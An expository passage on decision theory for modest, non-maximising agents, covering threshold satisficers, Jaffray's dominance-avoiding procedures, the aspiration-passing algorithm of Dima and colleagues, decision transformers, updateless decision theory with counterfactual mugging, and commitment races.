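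Dynamic programming normally avoids this by starting with the last decisions, finding the best continuation from each, and using the results to settle earlier decisions, so it never has to compare whole plans. But it works only if the best continuation from a point doesn't depend on the rest of the tree, which holds when the agent's choices are dynamically consistent and separable. A threshold satisficer's choices lack at least one of these properties in the coin example, so the agent goes wrong if it works backwards and applies its threshold of 10 at every point.

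The highest expected value the agent can reach before the toss is the average of the highest it can reach after heads and after tails, and the same is true of the lowest. The agent can therefore use dynamic programming to calculate these averages, and use some other device to keep its later choices consistent with the whole plan.

### Jaffray's two procedures

Jaffray aims to keep an agent from ending up with a dominated plan. One plan dominates another if it does at least as well however events turn out, and better in at least one case.

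In the procedure he calls justifiable choice, each later self promises only that every choice it makes will belong to some undominated plan. The agent strikes all other choices from the tree and then acts as a sophisticated chooser in what remains. To find which choices to keep, it assigns positive weights to the possible events, as if they were probabilities, and uses dynamic programming to find the plan with the highest weighted average. No plan can dominate that one. The agent repeats this with different weights and keeps every choice that appears in one of the resulting plans.

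Justifiable choice protects the agent from money pumps. Paying a fee to return to an earlier position can't be part of an undominated plan, because an agent that refuses keeps the fee and has the same opportunities. For a similar reason, the agent never pays to avoid information. But it can still end up with a dominated plan. In Jaffray's example, an opening move leads by chance to one of two points, one offering options 1 and 2 and the other offering options 3 and 4. The combinations "1 and 4" and "2 and 3" are both undominated, so none of the four options is ruled out. Because the agent dislikes unknown odds, it then chooses 1 at one point and 3 at the other, and "2 and 4" dominates that combination.

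Full cooperation between the selves prevents this. The agent again works backwards, but at each point it considers only continuations that belong entirely to a single undominated plan, so it can't combine individually good parts into a dominated plan. Later selves agree to follow whichever continuation an earlier self selects, even if they prefer another. The agent is then certain to end up with an undominated plan.

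Jaffray also describes a limited form of cooperation, in which each self accepts a continuation if its value is within a set amount of the best one the self could enforce. In the urn example, with the numbers used earlier, the self after heads gets a bet it values at 27 when it could have had one worth 33.3, so it cooperates only if the limit is at least 6.3. If the limit is too low, the selves may reject every candidate, and the procedure then produces no plan.

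Justifiable choice fixes version A. "20 on heads, 2 on tails" dominates "10 on heads, 2 on tails", so the agent rules out the 10 and takes the 20. In version B, the gamble may pay 100 or nothing, so neither it nor the 2 dominates the other, and an agent that follows justifiable choice still gambles after tails. Under full cooperation, the self after tails would accept the 2 if that were the plan, but the self at the start finds both plans good enough and could pick either.

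Neither procedure guarantees a plan that meets the threshold. Suppose heads paid 18 for sure and the gamble on tails had only a 1% chance of winning 100. A plan to gamble would have an expected value of 9.5, yet no other plan would dominate it, because it might pay 100.

### How a target passes from step to step

Dima and colleagues build the target into the procedure. Their agent stores an aspiration instead of a plan. The aspiration is the expected total the agent currently aims to collect from that point on, and the agent adjusts it at every step so that the aspirations on the different branches average to the original one.

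The method applies to tasks with a finite number of states, none of which the agent can visit twice, and with known probabilities for where each action leads. Every step adds some amount to a running total. The agent's job is to bring the expected total into a given range, and the method doesn't assume that a higher total is better. With a single total to keep track of, the agent proceeds as follows:

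1. Before acting, it works backwards to find the feasible range of each state and each action, which runs from the lowest to the highest expected total it could still collect from there.
2. In each state, it gives every available action its own target, by moving the state's target into the action's feasible range and narrowing it if it doesn't fit.
3. It picks one action freely, by any criterion the designer likes. If that action's target is too high or too low, it also picks a counterweight from the other side. It then chooses probabilities for the two so that the mixture meets the state's target, and makes the freely chosen action as likely as it can.
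4. It draws one of the two actions at random, remembers that action's target, and acts.
5. When it sees which state has come up, it converts the action's target into a target for that state and returns to step 2.

The conversion in step 5 keeps the target's relative position. Suppose the action's feasible range runs from L to H, and its target lies a fraction λ of the way up, at L + λ(H − L). If the new state's range runs from l to h, the new target is l + λ(h − l). L is the probability-weighted average, over the possible next states, of the low end plus whatever the agent collects on the way. H is the same average with the high ends. The new targets plus the amounts collected therefore average exactly L + λ(H − L).

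We can show that the agent keeps to its original target by working backward from the end of the task. At the end, the agent can receive nothing more, so the only feasible target is 0, and the agent meets it. Suppose the agent meets every target it might receive in later states. Then, by the averaging in step 5, it also meets the target of the action that leads to those states, and by the mixing in step 3, it meets the target of the state in which it chose that action. Repeating this argument back to the start shows that the expected total falls within the original range, provided that the range was feasible and the agent has the probabilities right. The argument also covers targets with an upper limit, which the proof for the conservative rule does not.

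### Version B with a target of 10

Suppose the agent in version B aims for an expected total of exactly 10. The lowest expected total it could get is 6, by taking the 10 on heads and the 2 on tails, and the highest is 16, by taking the 20 and gambling. The target of 10 is therefore 40% of the way up the range, so on each branch the agent sets its target 40% of the way up that branch's range.

| Point | Feasible range | Target | How the agent meets it |
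|---|---|---|---|
| Before the toss | 6 to 16 | 10 | Passes on 14 or 6 |
| After heads | 10 to 20 | 14 | 20 with a 40% chance, otherwise 10 |
| After tails | 2 to 12 | 6 | Gambles with a 40% chance, otherwise takes 2 |

The average of 14 and 6 is 10, as required. After tails, the agent no longer insists on 10, because the higher target after heads makes up the difference. The plan "20 on heads, 2 on tails" met the threshold in the same way, because the 20 on heads offset the 2 on tails.

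But the agent doesn't follow that plan, which is worth 11 and never involves the gamble. The agent gambles in 20% of all runs and passes up the 20 in 30% of them. Setting the target to 11 makes this worse, because 11 lies halfway up the range and the agent would then gamble half the time after tails.

The agent behaves exactly as if it had tossed a weighted coin at the start and become a maximiser with 40% probability and a minimiser otherwise. This is because version B offers only two options at each point, the one a maximiser would take and the one a minimiser would take. If tails also offered a sure 6, the agent could take that every time. A richer environment would usually offer many moderate actions, and Dima and colleagues intend the free choice in step 3 to favour the safer ones.

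A designer can also prevent the gambling in version B directly. Dima and colleagues allow narrower ranges that run between the values of reference policies instead of between the lowest and highest possible values. Suppose the designer uses "10 on heads, 2 on tails", worth 6, as the low reference and "20 on heads, 2 on tails", worth 11, as the high one. The target of 10 now lies 80% of the way from 6 to 11. After heads, the agent aims for 18, so it takes the 20 with an 80% chance and the 10 otherwise. After tails, both references take the 2, so the agent aims for 2 and never gambles, but it still averages 10 overall.

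The method also works with several totals at once, and the agent can use one to track the probability of an unwanted event. For example, a designer could ask for an expected total of at least 10 and at most a 5% chance of gambling. Since the coin lands tails half the time, the agent could gamble at most 10% of the time after tails. The plan "20 on heads, 2 on tails" meets both requirements. With two totals, the feasible ranges become flat shapes, which the algorithm approximates with triangles that have a reference policy at each corner.

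Both remedies require the designer to know beforehand which actions count as drastic. A modest goal was originally supposed to make such a list unnecessary.

### How a satisficer can acquire an upper limit

A threshold satisficer sets only a lower limit, so its target range runs from the threshold up to the highest feasible value. Dima and colleagues remark that such an agent can acquire an upper limit later. This can happen because of how the algorithm passes on a range instead of a single number. It takes the middle of the range, converts that point as in step 5, and puts a range of the same width around the result, shrinking it if it doesn't fit.

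In version A, the feasible range before the toss runs from 6 to 11, so "at least 10" means a target range of 10 to 11. The midpoint of that target, 10.5, is 90% of the way from 6 to 11. After heads, the feasible range runs from 10 to 20, and the point 90% of the way up is 19. The target range keeps its width of 1, so the agent now aims for an expected total between 18.5 and 19.5. To do that, it must take the 10 between 5% and 15% of the time instead of always taking the 20. The expected total for the whole task is then between 10.25 and 10.75.

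The upper limit appears because the feasible range is 10 wide after heads but only 5 wide before the toss. In version B, all the ranges are 10 wide, so "at least 10" becomes "at least 14" after heads and "at least 6" after tails, with no upper limits.

Dima and colleagues treat the upper limits as an advantage because they make the agent avoid maximising in more situations than an ordinary satisficer does. But in version A, where taking the 20 is harmless, the agent gains nothing by giving it up now and then to stay below 19.5. The designer can avoid this by converting both ends of the range separately, a variant that Dima and colleagues mention for tasks with a single total. In version A, 10 lies 80% of the way up and 11 lies at the top, so the range after heads becomes 18 to 20. The agent may then always take the 20, or take the 10 up to one time in five, the most it can without missing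 the threshold.

### Memory, computing time and later work

The agent needs to remember only its current target, which summarizes everything relevant about the branches that chance has ruled out. Two agents can face the same options and act differently because they arrived with different targets, so their choices aren't separable in the usual sense. But if the target is treated as part of the situation, the rest of the tree no longer matters, and the agent can decide one step at a time.

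If the agent in version B forgot its target after tails and started again with 10, it would gamble too often. Since 10 is 80% of the way up a range from 2 to 12, the agent would gamble 80% of the time instead of 40%.

The agent does not strictly need even this memory. Dima and colleagues use the fact that every policy with memory has a memoryless counterpart with the same expected total. Suppose an agent reaches some state equally often with a target of 14 and with a target of 6. A fixed rule worth 10 in that state would give the same overall average. The designer has to work out such a rule before the task begins, since it depends on how often the agent arrives with each target. This is simple in version B, because heads and tails are different states. An agent programmed to take the 20 on 40% of heads and gamble on 40% of tails behaves exactly like one that calculates the targets of 14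 and 6 along the way.

The calculations remain manageable in large tasks. The preparation work grows in proportion to the number of possible transitions, meaning combinations of a state, an action and a next state. The ten-round task has 2^1023 plans but only about 1.4 million transitions. After the preparation, the work at each step grows in proportion to the number of available actions and doesn't depend on the number of states.

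Tracking several totals takes more work, and the agent also needs suitable reference policies. Dima and colleagues couldn't prove how long the search for these policies takes, so they tested it on random ten-round tasks, running 1,000 simulations for each number of totals from one to eight. With d totals, the search needed fewer than 2d + 1 attempts on average. Their preliminary experiments also suggest that an agent with a single total could learn its reference policies by trial and error, without knowing the probabilities beforehand.

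The algorithm came out of SatisfIA, a research project on non-maximising agents that Jobst Heitzig leads at the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research. The more recent *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025) instead explores AI agents that explicitly empower people and manage the balance of power between people and AI. As the title indicates, these agents do maximise, though softly. The word "aspiration" also has an older use in game theory, which *Aspiration-based Perturbed Learning Automata in Games with Noisy Utility Measurements. Part A* (2025) continues, for players who learn from their payoffs and look for alternatives until the result is acceptable. These players adjust their behaviour over repeated games, but they don't divide one target among the branches of a plan.

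### Models that take a desired return as input

Some trained systems also act on a numerical target. In *Decision Transformer*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2021) trained a transformer, the kind of neural network behind language models, on recorded runs of various tasks. At each step, the model is given the amount of reward still to come in that run and learns to predict the recorded action. To use the model, someone specifies a desired total reward. After each action, the program subtracts the reward just received and sets the remainder as the new target. The approach is still in use, and the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) devotes a chapter to it and its variants. Its performance seems to depend more on the target than on the transformer. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) reports that a simpler network with the same kind of target matched the decision transformer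 on most of the movement tasks in a standard benchmark.

Dima and colleagues describe the decision transformer's goal as making the expected return equal a particular value, which sounds like their own goal, but the target changes differently. A decision transformer lowers its target only when it receives a reward, and the coin toss gives none. If its target is 10 before the toss, it still aims for 10 after either result. After heads, the recorded runs that earned 10 are those that took the 10, so the model does the same. In version A it then gets 2 on tails and averages 6, the same as a satisficer that always takes the 10 after heads. In version B no recorded run earned exactly 10 after tails, so its training doesn't determine what it will do there.

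If heads did bring an immediate reward of, say, 8, the model's remaining target would be only 2. Good luck would then lower its target in the branch where it could most easily earn extra. When heads improves its prospects, an agent that passes targets on as Dima and colleagues propose instead raises its target there from 10 to 14, so that it can accept less after tails.

Chance causes a further problem, which *You Can't Count on Luck* (Paster, McIlraith and Ba, 2022) demonstrates with a small gambling task. One action always gives a reward of 1. Another gives 1 half the time but loses enough otherwise to average −2.5. A model asked for a return of 1 learns from all the recorded runs that earned 1, including the lucky gambles, but not from the gambles that failed. A third of those runs took the bad gamble, so the model takes it a third of the time and averages −0.17. More data doesn't help,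 because the proportion of lucky runs stays the same.

For the same reason, asking for a high return favours actions that might yield a lot over actions with a good average return, as *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* points out. In version B, a model asked for 100 would gamble after every tails, even if the chance of winning were 1%, because only the gamble can yield 100.

Paster and colleagues propose a method called ESPER that conditions on an expected return instead. It groups recorded runs so that a run's group gives no information about its luck, then labels each run with its group's average return. With scores scaled so that 1 is the best possible, ESPER scored 1.0 on the gambling task and the ordinary method scored −0.02. On the puzzle game 2048, the scores were 0.81 and 0.57. An ESPER agent's target is an average over luck, as it is in target-passing. After the toss,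 though, someone still has to decide what average to ask for on each branch, and asking for 10 on both would bring back the satisficer's original problem.

A more basic difficulty is that the models often respond only weakly to the return they are asked for. *Return-to-Go Is More Than a Number* (Yang and Zhang, 2026) compares several versions of the decision transformer and finds a large gap between the requested return and the actual one. In a task with a simulated running robot, changing the request made almost no difference. Yang and Zhang therefore train a second network to estimate the return an action will bring, and penalise the model whenever a higher request leads it to an action with a lower estimate. This makes the model follow requests much more closely. However, the tests mainly used simulated robots from a standard benchmark, and Paster and colleagues note that such tasks involve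 little or no chance, so the results don't show whether the model could divide a target between heads and tails.

According to *Beyond Autoregressive RTG* (2026), researchers generally set these models' initial target above the highest theoretically possible return, to push them towards higher rewards. Yang and Zhang prove that, under certain assumptions, a model trained with their method chooses the action with the highest estimated return as the requested return grows without limit. A model that takes a target as input is therefore a maximiser when used in this way.

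### Whether passing on a target changes the agent's preferences

Target-passing is closest to revision, one of Gustafsson's six versions of resoluteness, in which adopting a plan makes the agent prefer whatever the plan prescribes. Before the toss, the agent in version B wants an expected total of 10. After tails it wants 6, and gambling 40% of the time gives it exactly 6, so it doesn't act against a preference.

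Machina's approach suggests another description, in which the agent has a single goal throughout, an expected total of 10 over the whole tree, and the branch targets of 14 and 6 are only steps in a calculation. The agent behaves the same way under both descriptions, so a designer doesn't have to choose between them.

Gustafsson's main objection to revision is that an agent that replaces its preferences to avoid a loss concedes that the original ones were faulty. A designer can accept this, because the target of 10 was meant as an average over the whole task, not as a requirement after tails. He also objects that a complete decision tree has to show revising and not revising as separate options. In the algorithm of Dima and colleagues, the agent doesn't have that choice, because updating the target is part of the program. An agent that could rewrite its own code would have the choice, and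 the designer would then need some further reason to expect the updates to continue.

The revision is also limited. Only the target changes, and the designer can work out each possible value in advance.

But target-passing doesn't prevent exploitation, and exploitation can make the agent more dangerous. Suppose a trader offers to take 1 point from every outcome in version B before the toss. The feasible range drops to 5 to 15. The agent can still reach an expected total of exactly 10, so it has no reason to refuse. But 10 is now halfway up the range instead of 40% of the way up, and the agent makes up for the lost point by gambling half the time after tails.

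## Updateless decision theory and the resolute satisficer

In version B, an agent that passes targets down the branches aims for an expected total of 10 before the toss and 6 after tails. An updateless agent instead keeps judging complete plans by its original beliefs, and at each point it does what the best plan prescribes. Wei Dai described this way of choosing in *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009), and it was later named "updateless decision theory", or UDT. UDT closely resembles resolute choice, but it grew out of puzzles about predictors and copied minds, which none of the decision trees considered so far contain.

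### Choosing an output for every input

Dai asks the reader to imagine being an AI's decision algorithm. The algorithm takes everything the AI remembers and perceives as input and returns an output. Any program that runs this algorithm, or a logically equivalent one, on the same input will get the same output. Dai treats the physical universe as a program that contains the algorithm. The choice of output therefore affects what happens wherever something runs the algorithm or predicts it accurately.

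The AI has a list of programs that might describe its universe and a utility function over the ways they could run. For each possible output, it estimates how all the programs would run if it returned that output, and it returns the output with the highest expected utility. When it sees that a coin has landed tails, it keeps the heads programs on the list and ignores them only if its output doesn't affect them.

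This matters in counterfactual mugging, a puzzle that Vladimir Nesov introduced in March 2009, according to *Timeline of decision theory*. Omega, a very good predictor, tosses a fair coin. On one result it asks the agent for $100, and on the other it pays the agent $10,000, but only if it predicts that the agent would have handed over the $100. In Dai's version, the AI starts with $100. An AI that pays when asked ends with either nothing or $10,100, an average of $5,050, while one that refuses always ends with $100.

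An agent that updates on Omega's request sees only a loss of $100, so it refuses. Dai's AI still counts the branch where Omega pays out, so it hands over the money. The reasoning in *Another attempt to explain UDT* (2010) is that the decision logically affects both branches, and they have equal weight.

An updateless agent can still learn from evidence. In another of Dai's examples, an AI watches someone draw balls from an urn that holds five red and five white balls. Before each draw, the AI states a probability of red, and its score is the logarithm of the probability it gave to the colour that appears. The plan with the best average score is to state the proportion of red balls left, so after one red ball the AI says 4/9. A Bayesian would give the same answers, but the AI arrives at them by choosing a plan that makes its answers depend on what it has seen.

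Dai's first design, UDT 1.0, had a flaw that the LessWrong wiki page *Updateless Decision Theory* illustrates with a game. The agent sees how a coin landed and chooses between $10 and $20. The experimenter also simulates what the agent would have chosen if the coin had landed the other way, and pays nothing if the two choices differ. UDT 1.0 evaluates each output separately, so if it expects its counterpart to choose $10, it chooses $10 too. Dai's 2010 revision, UDT 1.1, compares plans that cover both coin outcomes and always chooses $20.

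McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, writes out the revised version. For every plan f, the agent calculates

EU(f) = Σ M(f, E) × U(E),

where the sum runs over the possible histories E, M(f, E) is the probability of E if the agent follows f, and U(E) is the utility of E. The calculation uses no input. The agent picks the plan f* with the highest value and, on receiving an input X, returns f*(X). McAllister adds that an agent that remembers f* never has to repeat the calculation.

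### UDT and the independence axiom

Dai's *Indexical uncertainty and the Axiom of Independence* (2009), published two months before the post on UDT, describes a case where independence seems to fail. Indexical uncertainty is uncertainty about where or when one is in the world. Suppose someone copies a sleeping person, and the original and the copy wake in identical rooms, each with three buttons. Button A gives vaccine A, button B gives vaccine B, and button C gives vaccine A to the original and vaccine B to the copy. The goal is for at least one of them to get a vaccine that works.

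They should both press C, because the pair then tries both vaccines. For someone who can't tell whether they are the original, pressing C gives an even chance of either vaccine. If the two vaccines look equally good, independence implies that a mixture of them is no better than either alone. But here the mixture is better, because the value of getting vaccine A depends on what happens in the other room.

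Dai at first thought independence was safe for ordinary uncertainty, since only one possible world is actual. Nesov replied that the problem affects every kind of uncertainty, and that the agent should choose one strategy for all the situations it might be in. In a 2026 comment on *On The Independence Axiom*, Dai described UDT as partly a result of that exchange. The coin example has the same structure, because whether 10 on heads is enough for a satisficer depends on what it would get on tails.

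The mathematician Scott Garrabrant went further in a 2022 comment on *Why the focus on expected utility maximisers*, where he argued that agents that are stable under self-reflection needn't have a utility function, though he doesn't claim that they can't. Every argument for expected utility he knows of relies on the assumption that once an agent makes an observation, it stops caring about the possible worlds where the observation went differently. This is the separability that resolute choosers give up. Garrabrant holds that agents that are stable under self-reflection keep caring about those worlds, so the usual arguments for independence don't apply to them.

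A reader of *On The Independence Axiom* objected that UDT only seems to break the axiom when one looks at single choices. A UDT agent ranks complete plans with an ordinary utility function, so that ranking obeys independence. This is correct for the versions Dai and McAllister wrote down, but Garrabrant pointed out in the discussion of his comment that UDT could start from any ranking of lotteries, including one that violates independence. Each plan produces a lottery, and the agent takes the plan whose lottery it ranks highest. How an agent ranks lotteries is separate from whether it updates before ranking them, so a threshold satisficer can be updateless.

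Dai's original formula already allows for this. It assigns utility to the whole combination of histories, one for each program on the list, so the value of what happens on heads may depend on what happens on tails. In the coin example, suppose the utility is the average of the two results, capped at 10. Then "20 on heads, 2 on tails" gets 10 and "10 on heads, 2 on tails" gets 6. A UDT agent with this utility function behaves as a threshold satisficer, although formally it maximises. Independence doesn't constrain the agent, because both branches are parts of a single outcome and no lottery remains. Dai's formula takes expectations only over uncertainty about mathematics, and Dai called even that a "temporary placeholder" but in 2026 knew of no better answer.

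### How UDT differs from resolute choice

Some people who know both literatures think resolute choice anticipated UDT's main idea. In both theories, the agent ranks complete plans from the start and lets branches that chance has ruled out affect what it does.

A resolute chooser keeps to a plan it has actually adopted, whereas a UDT agent acts as if it had made every commitment it would have wanted to make, including those it never thought of. Suppose Omega turns up unannounced, with the coin already showing tails. A resolute chooser that never considered such a game has no plan to keep, but a UDT agent works out that the best plan would have been to pay, and pays. One reader of *On The Independence Axiom* disliked resolute choice because it needs a special moment at which the agent fixes its strategy, which is awkward outside toy problems with a clear starting point.

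Resolute choice also doesn't settle how a plan affects a predictor. Causal decision theory counts only what an act causes, whereas evidential decision theory also counts what the act is evidence for. According to the wiki page, the two differ if Omega predicts by scanning the agent's mind. Before the scan, a causal reasoner would commit to paying, because the commitment will show up in the scan. After the scan, it would refuse to commit, even if it didn't yet know how the coin had landed, because it can no longer change the scan. An evidential reasoner would still commit at that point. A resolute chooser that reasons causally therefore pays only if it adopted its plan before the scan. UDT has no such deadline, since the agent's decision and Omega's prediction depend on the same algorithm.

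Now suppose that Omega replaces the coin with a digit of pi that the agent has not yet calculated. To value the plan of paying, the agent needs a probability for what the digit is, but ordinary probability theory gives every mathematical fact a probability of 0 or 1. Dai assumed that the AI had a "mathematical intuition" that would supply the missing probabilities. According to the wiki page, nobody has properly formalised this kind of uncertainty, and much research on UDT concerns it. A UDT agent even has to be uncertain about its own decisions, because it hasn't yet worked them out. McClennen's agents face only ordinary chances. They could adopt a plan before calculating the digit, but someone would have to tell them what odds to use.

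The theories also differ in whether commitment takes effort. A resolute agent may have to act against what it now prefers, but a UDT agent faces no such conflict because it never views the $100 as simply a loss. In this respect it is closer to Machina's agents, whose preferences always cover the whole decision tree.

*Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* brings back the effort of keeping a resolution. It suggests treating functional decision theory (FDT), MIRI's variant of UDT, as advice about commitment instead of a theory of rational choice. A person makes a single resolution now to do, in every future situation, whatever it would have been good to have committed to. This gives the same recommendations as FDT without claiming that each resulting act is rational in itself. The post compares the resolve to loyalty to one's past self and leaves open whether anyone could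 keep it with their life at stake.

This framing fits the standard philosophical view of such cases, which Wolfgang Schwarz explains in *On Functional Decision Theory*: an agent can be better off being irrational. In one example, Donald has committed an indiscretion, and Stormy considers blackmailing him. If he were known to expose blackmailers even when doing so harmed him, she would leave him alone. On the standard view, he would be better off with that disposition, but acting on it would still be irrational.

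In a related defence of standard decision theory, Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne described agents that the theory leads into disaster because they can't bind themselves, and argued that this doesn't count against the theory. Meacham (2009), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, thinks we should reject that claim. Meacham's own proposal is to do as you would have bound yourself to do, and *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* names it as FDT's closest academic relative.

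### The updateless satisficer

An updateless satisficer accepts any plan whose expected value, calculated from its original beliefs, reaches the threshold. It then follows an accepted plan whatever it observes. In version A only one plan reaches the threshold, so the agent takes the 20 after heads. In version B three plans do, and the agent has to stick to one of them.

An updateless maximiser with a single best plan can work out its plan again at every point and always get the same answer, but a satisficer might get different answers. Suppose a satisficer works out its plan only after the toss, and chooses the acceptable plan with the smallest prize at the point it has reached. After heads it selects "10 on heads, gamble on tails" and takes the 10. After tails it selects "20 on heads, 2 on tails" and takes the 2. Each action belongs to an acceptable plan, but together they amount to "10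 on heads, 2 on tails", which is worth 6.

Breaking ties at random causes a similar problem in the wiki page's game. With a threshold of 10, "always choose $10" and "always choose $20" both pass. If the agent and its simulated counterpart each pick one of these plans at random, they agree only half the time, and the expected value falls to 7.5. The agent can avoid this by fixing its plan before anyone simulates it, or by breaking ties with a rule that always ranks complete plans the same way. For McAllister, remembering the plan only saves computation. But a satisficer with several acceptable plans may need to remember its plan to reach the threshold, so it still needs something like the resolute chooser's act of adopting a plan.

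Agents have a stronger need for resoluteness when they face predictors. Suppose the agent's threshold is 1,000 and Omega, a predictor, tosses a fair coin. On tails, the agent has 1,050 and Omega asks it for 100. On heads, the agent receives 10,000 if it would have paid on tails, and nothing otherwise.

| Plan | Heads | Tails | Expected value at the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay on tails | 10,000 | 950 | 5,475 |
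| Refuse on tails | 0 | 1,050 | 525 |

At the start, paying is the only acceptable plan. But a satisficer that re-evaluates its options after tails finds 1,050 good enough and 950 not. It therefore strictly prefers to refuse, and the conservative rule allows it to. Omega foresees this, so the agent gets nothing on heads, and its behaviour is worth 525 although it adopted a plan worth 5,475. The proof that the conservative rule secures the threshold holds only where no predictor is involved.

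Here, unlike in version B, the agent can reach its threshold only if it is fully resolute. It has to either pay despite its new preference or, like an updateless agent, never form that preference.

However, the conservative rule fails only when paying would take the agent below its threshold. If it had 1,200 on tails, paying would leave it with 1,100. Both amounts meet the threshold, so the agent has no strict preference for refusing and pays as planned. A maximiser that judges afresh always prefers to keep the 100, so the conservative rule never makes it pay.

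The updateless satisficer is also less dependable than an updateless maximiser when the predictor makes mistakes. If Omega predicts correctly with probability a, paying is worth 475 + 5,000a and refusing is worth 5,525 − 5,000a. An updateless maximiser pays as long as a is above 50.5%. For the satisficer, refusing is unacceptable only if a is above 90.5%. When Omega is right 90% of the time, refusing is worth 1,025 and paying 4,975, so the satisficer may do either. To make the satisficer deal reliably with imperfect predictors, a designer would have to raise the threshold or add a tie-breaking rule that favours paying.

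The same slack protects the satisficer from a well-known objection to FDT by the philosopher Will MacAskill. In the version given in *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment*, an agent must take one of two boxes. The right-hand box sprays glitter that takes hours to clean up. A predictor put a bomb in the left-hand box if it expected the agent to avoid that box on seeing a bomb there, and otherwise left it empty. The predictor errs once in a trillion trillion times. The agent sees a bomb in the left-hand box.

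An agent following FDT takes the left-hand box even when it holds the bomb, and burns to death, because an agent with that plan almost always finds the box empty and has nothing to clean. Critics find this absurd. An updateless satisficer can avoid it if a few hours of cleaning up glitter still leaves it above its threshold. Both plans then pass, and a tie-breaking rule that favours safe actions would select the glitter. Without such a rule, the satisficer might still take the bomb and die.

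### Which beliefs count as original

Greene (2013), in *Rationality and Success*, describes standard decision theory as demanding that agents privilege the perspective of the present, the time of decision. UDT privileges an earlier perspective, which has to be specified. Suppose a designer switches on the satisficer before Omega tosses the coin. It originally assigns heads a probability of one half, so it pays. If the designer instead switches it on after the toss, with the result already in its data, its original beliefs rule out heads. It then values paying at 950 and refusing at 1,050, so it refuses the same request.

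A comment on *Towards a New Decision Theory* suggests that an AI start from its creator's beliefs. The AI works out what its creator, given unlimited time, would have entered for the present situation in a table covering every possible input. A creator who wrote the code before the toss would have entered "pay". This approach suits a satisficer whose designer set the threshold for a whole task, because the beliefs that matter are then those the designer had when setting it. But the agent also inherits the designer's mistakes.

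Abram Demski, who works on the theory of updateless agents, argued in 2026 that UDT has a drawback because it needs the agent's original beliefs, while causal and evidential decision theory need only its current ones. He still favours UDT in problems like counterfactual mugging, because he would judge a way of deciding by how well it does on average in the problem, and agents that pay do better. He also argues that an agent is a collection of decisions with a shared purpose, so good advice shouldn't set those decisions against each other.

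Demski allows for an agent that refuses to pay because it cares only about the actual world. Its values then depend partly on how the coin landed, so its decisions on the two branches serve slightly different purposes. A designer therefore has to decide what the threshold applies to. If the satisficer should average at least 1,000 over both branches, it should pay. If it should end up with at least 1,000 in the actual world, it is right to refuse on tails, even though an agent that refuses gets nothing on heads.

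Another objection is that a plan made at the start is made in ignorance. In a reply to Martín Soto's *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* (2024), Eliezer Yudkowsky denied that updateless agents have any reason to avoid information. Such an agent learns by reacting to new facts as its past self would have wanted. Suppose the satisficer might discover before the toss that Omega's coin lands tails 99.9% of the time. On those odds, paying averages about 959 and refusing about 1,049, so it can plan to pay if the coin seems fair and refuse if it turns out to be this biased.

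This works only if the original beliefs allowed for biased coins, because otherwise the plan would not include that condition. A satisficer's plan may also ignore evidence that its designer assumed it would use. In Dai's urn example, stating the proportion of red balls left scores about −7.98 over ten draws (using base-2 logarithms), and saying "one half" every time scores −10. With a threshold of −10, the satisficer could adopt the second plan and never look at the balls.

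Soto accepted Yudkowsky's point about learning but said the difficulty is that an agent has to decide in advance which information its actions should depend on. Depending on more information helps it respond well in some situations but makes it exploitable in others, and no rule for balancing the two works for every set of original beliefs.

### Races to commit first

The trade-off is hardest when updateless agents deal with one another. In the game of chicken, two drivers head straight for each other. Each most wants to go straight while the other swerves, but if both go straight they crash. A driver who expects the other to yield to anyone committed to going straight gains by committing. The other driver can reason the same way, so they enter a commitment race, in which each wants to commit first, before learning anything that would make yielding look sensible. Updatelessness can make the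 outcome worse, because an agent whose original beliefs favoured going straight whatever happens won't reconsider when it learns that the other driver has also committed to going straight.

Soto knows of no convincing argument that very intelligent agents would start from beliefs similar enough to prevent such crashes. Soto says Yudkowsky expects them to be clever enough to find agreements that leave nobody worse off than necessary. Soto replies that intelligence helps most with tasks of fixed difficulty. As an agent gets smarter, it gets better at beating humans at Go but no better at beating a copy of itself, and bargaining is more like playing the copy. Smarter parties find better ways to cooperate, but also better ways to grab a larger share.

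A modest threshold reduces the incentive to race, but only if it leaves some margin. Suppose each driver gets 10 if both swerve and 0 if they crash. If only one swerves, that driver gets 5 and the other gets 20. Two satisficers with a threshold of 10 could both swerve and be content. But if one of them thinks there is even a 1% chance that the other will go straight, swerving is worth 9.95 to it and going straight is worth 19.8. Only going straight then meets the threshold, so the satisficer behaves as aggressively as a maximiser. With a threshold of 9, swerving remains acceptable until that chance exceeds 20%.

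In *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever* (2023), Dai was no longer sure that UDT was even on the right track and listed problems it had exposed, describing most of them as still wide open. For example, UDT assumes that an agent doesn't value its own fate above that of its copies, which is hardly true of people. Another problem arises in a population of mostly updateless agents, with a few causal reasoners that nobody can identify. If they meet at random in one-off prisoner's dilemmas, the causal reasoners do better because they defect while the others cooperate. This is awkward for anyone who defends updatelessness on the ground that updateless agents do better, which is how McClennen defends resoluteness.

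A reader of *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* proposed limiting updatelessness to observations, so that agents would still update on the results of their own calculations. Thinking would then never put an agent at a disadvantage, so the agent would have less reason to commit hastily. It would refuse to pay when Omega used a digit of pi that the agent had since calculated, but the reader was willing to accept this loss because such cases seemed rare. Soto doubted that calculations can be sharply separated from observations, and warned that other agents might not accept the same limit and could profit from those that did.

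Open-minded updatelessness limits the commitment by having the agent revise its original beliefs when it thinks of a possibility they left out. The agent then chooses its plan by the revised beliefs, but it still doesn't update on ordinary observations. Soto sees this as a search for partial commitments that look safe given what we now know about game theory, and doesn't think it removes the trade-off. A satisficer that revises its beliefs may also find that a plan it accepted at the start was never worth as much as the threshold.

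## When a plan should be reopened

A resolute agent doesn't re-evaluate its plan as events unfold. This is easy to defend in the coin example, where the agent knows from the start everything that could happen. But when an agent meets an option that nobody thought of, or discovers that it had the odds wrong, refusing to re-evaluate seems stubborn.

### Three kinds of news

An agent following a plan may encounter an event that the plan provided for, discover a possibility that the plan left out, or find evidence that the beliefs or values behind the plan were mistaken.

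An agent that adopts the plan "20 on heads, 2 on tails" accepts a poor result on tails in return for a good one on heads. If the coin lands tails, the agent learns only which branch it is on, a possibility it had already taken into account. Resolute choice as McClennen defines it covers only news of this kind, because it requires only that the agent do what its plan prescribes for the point it has reached.

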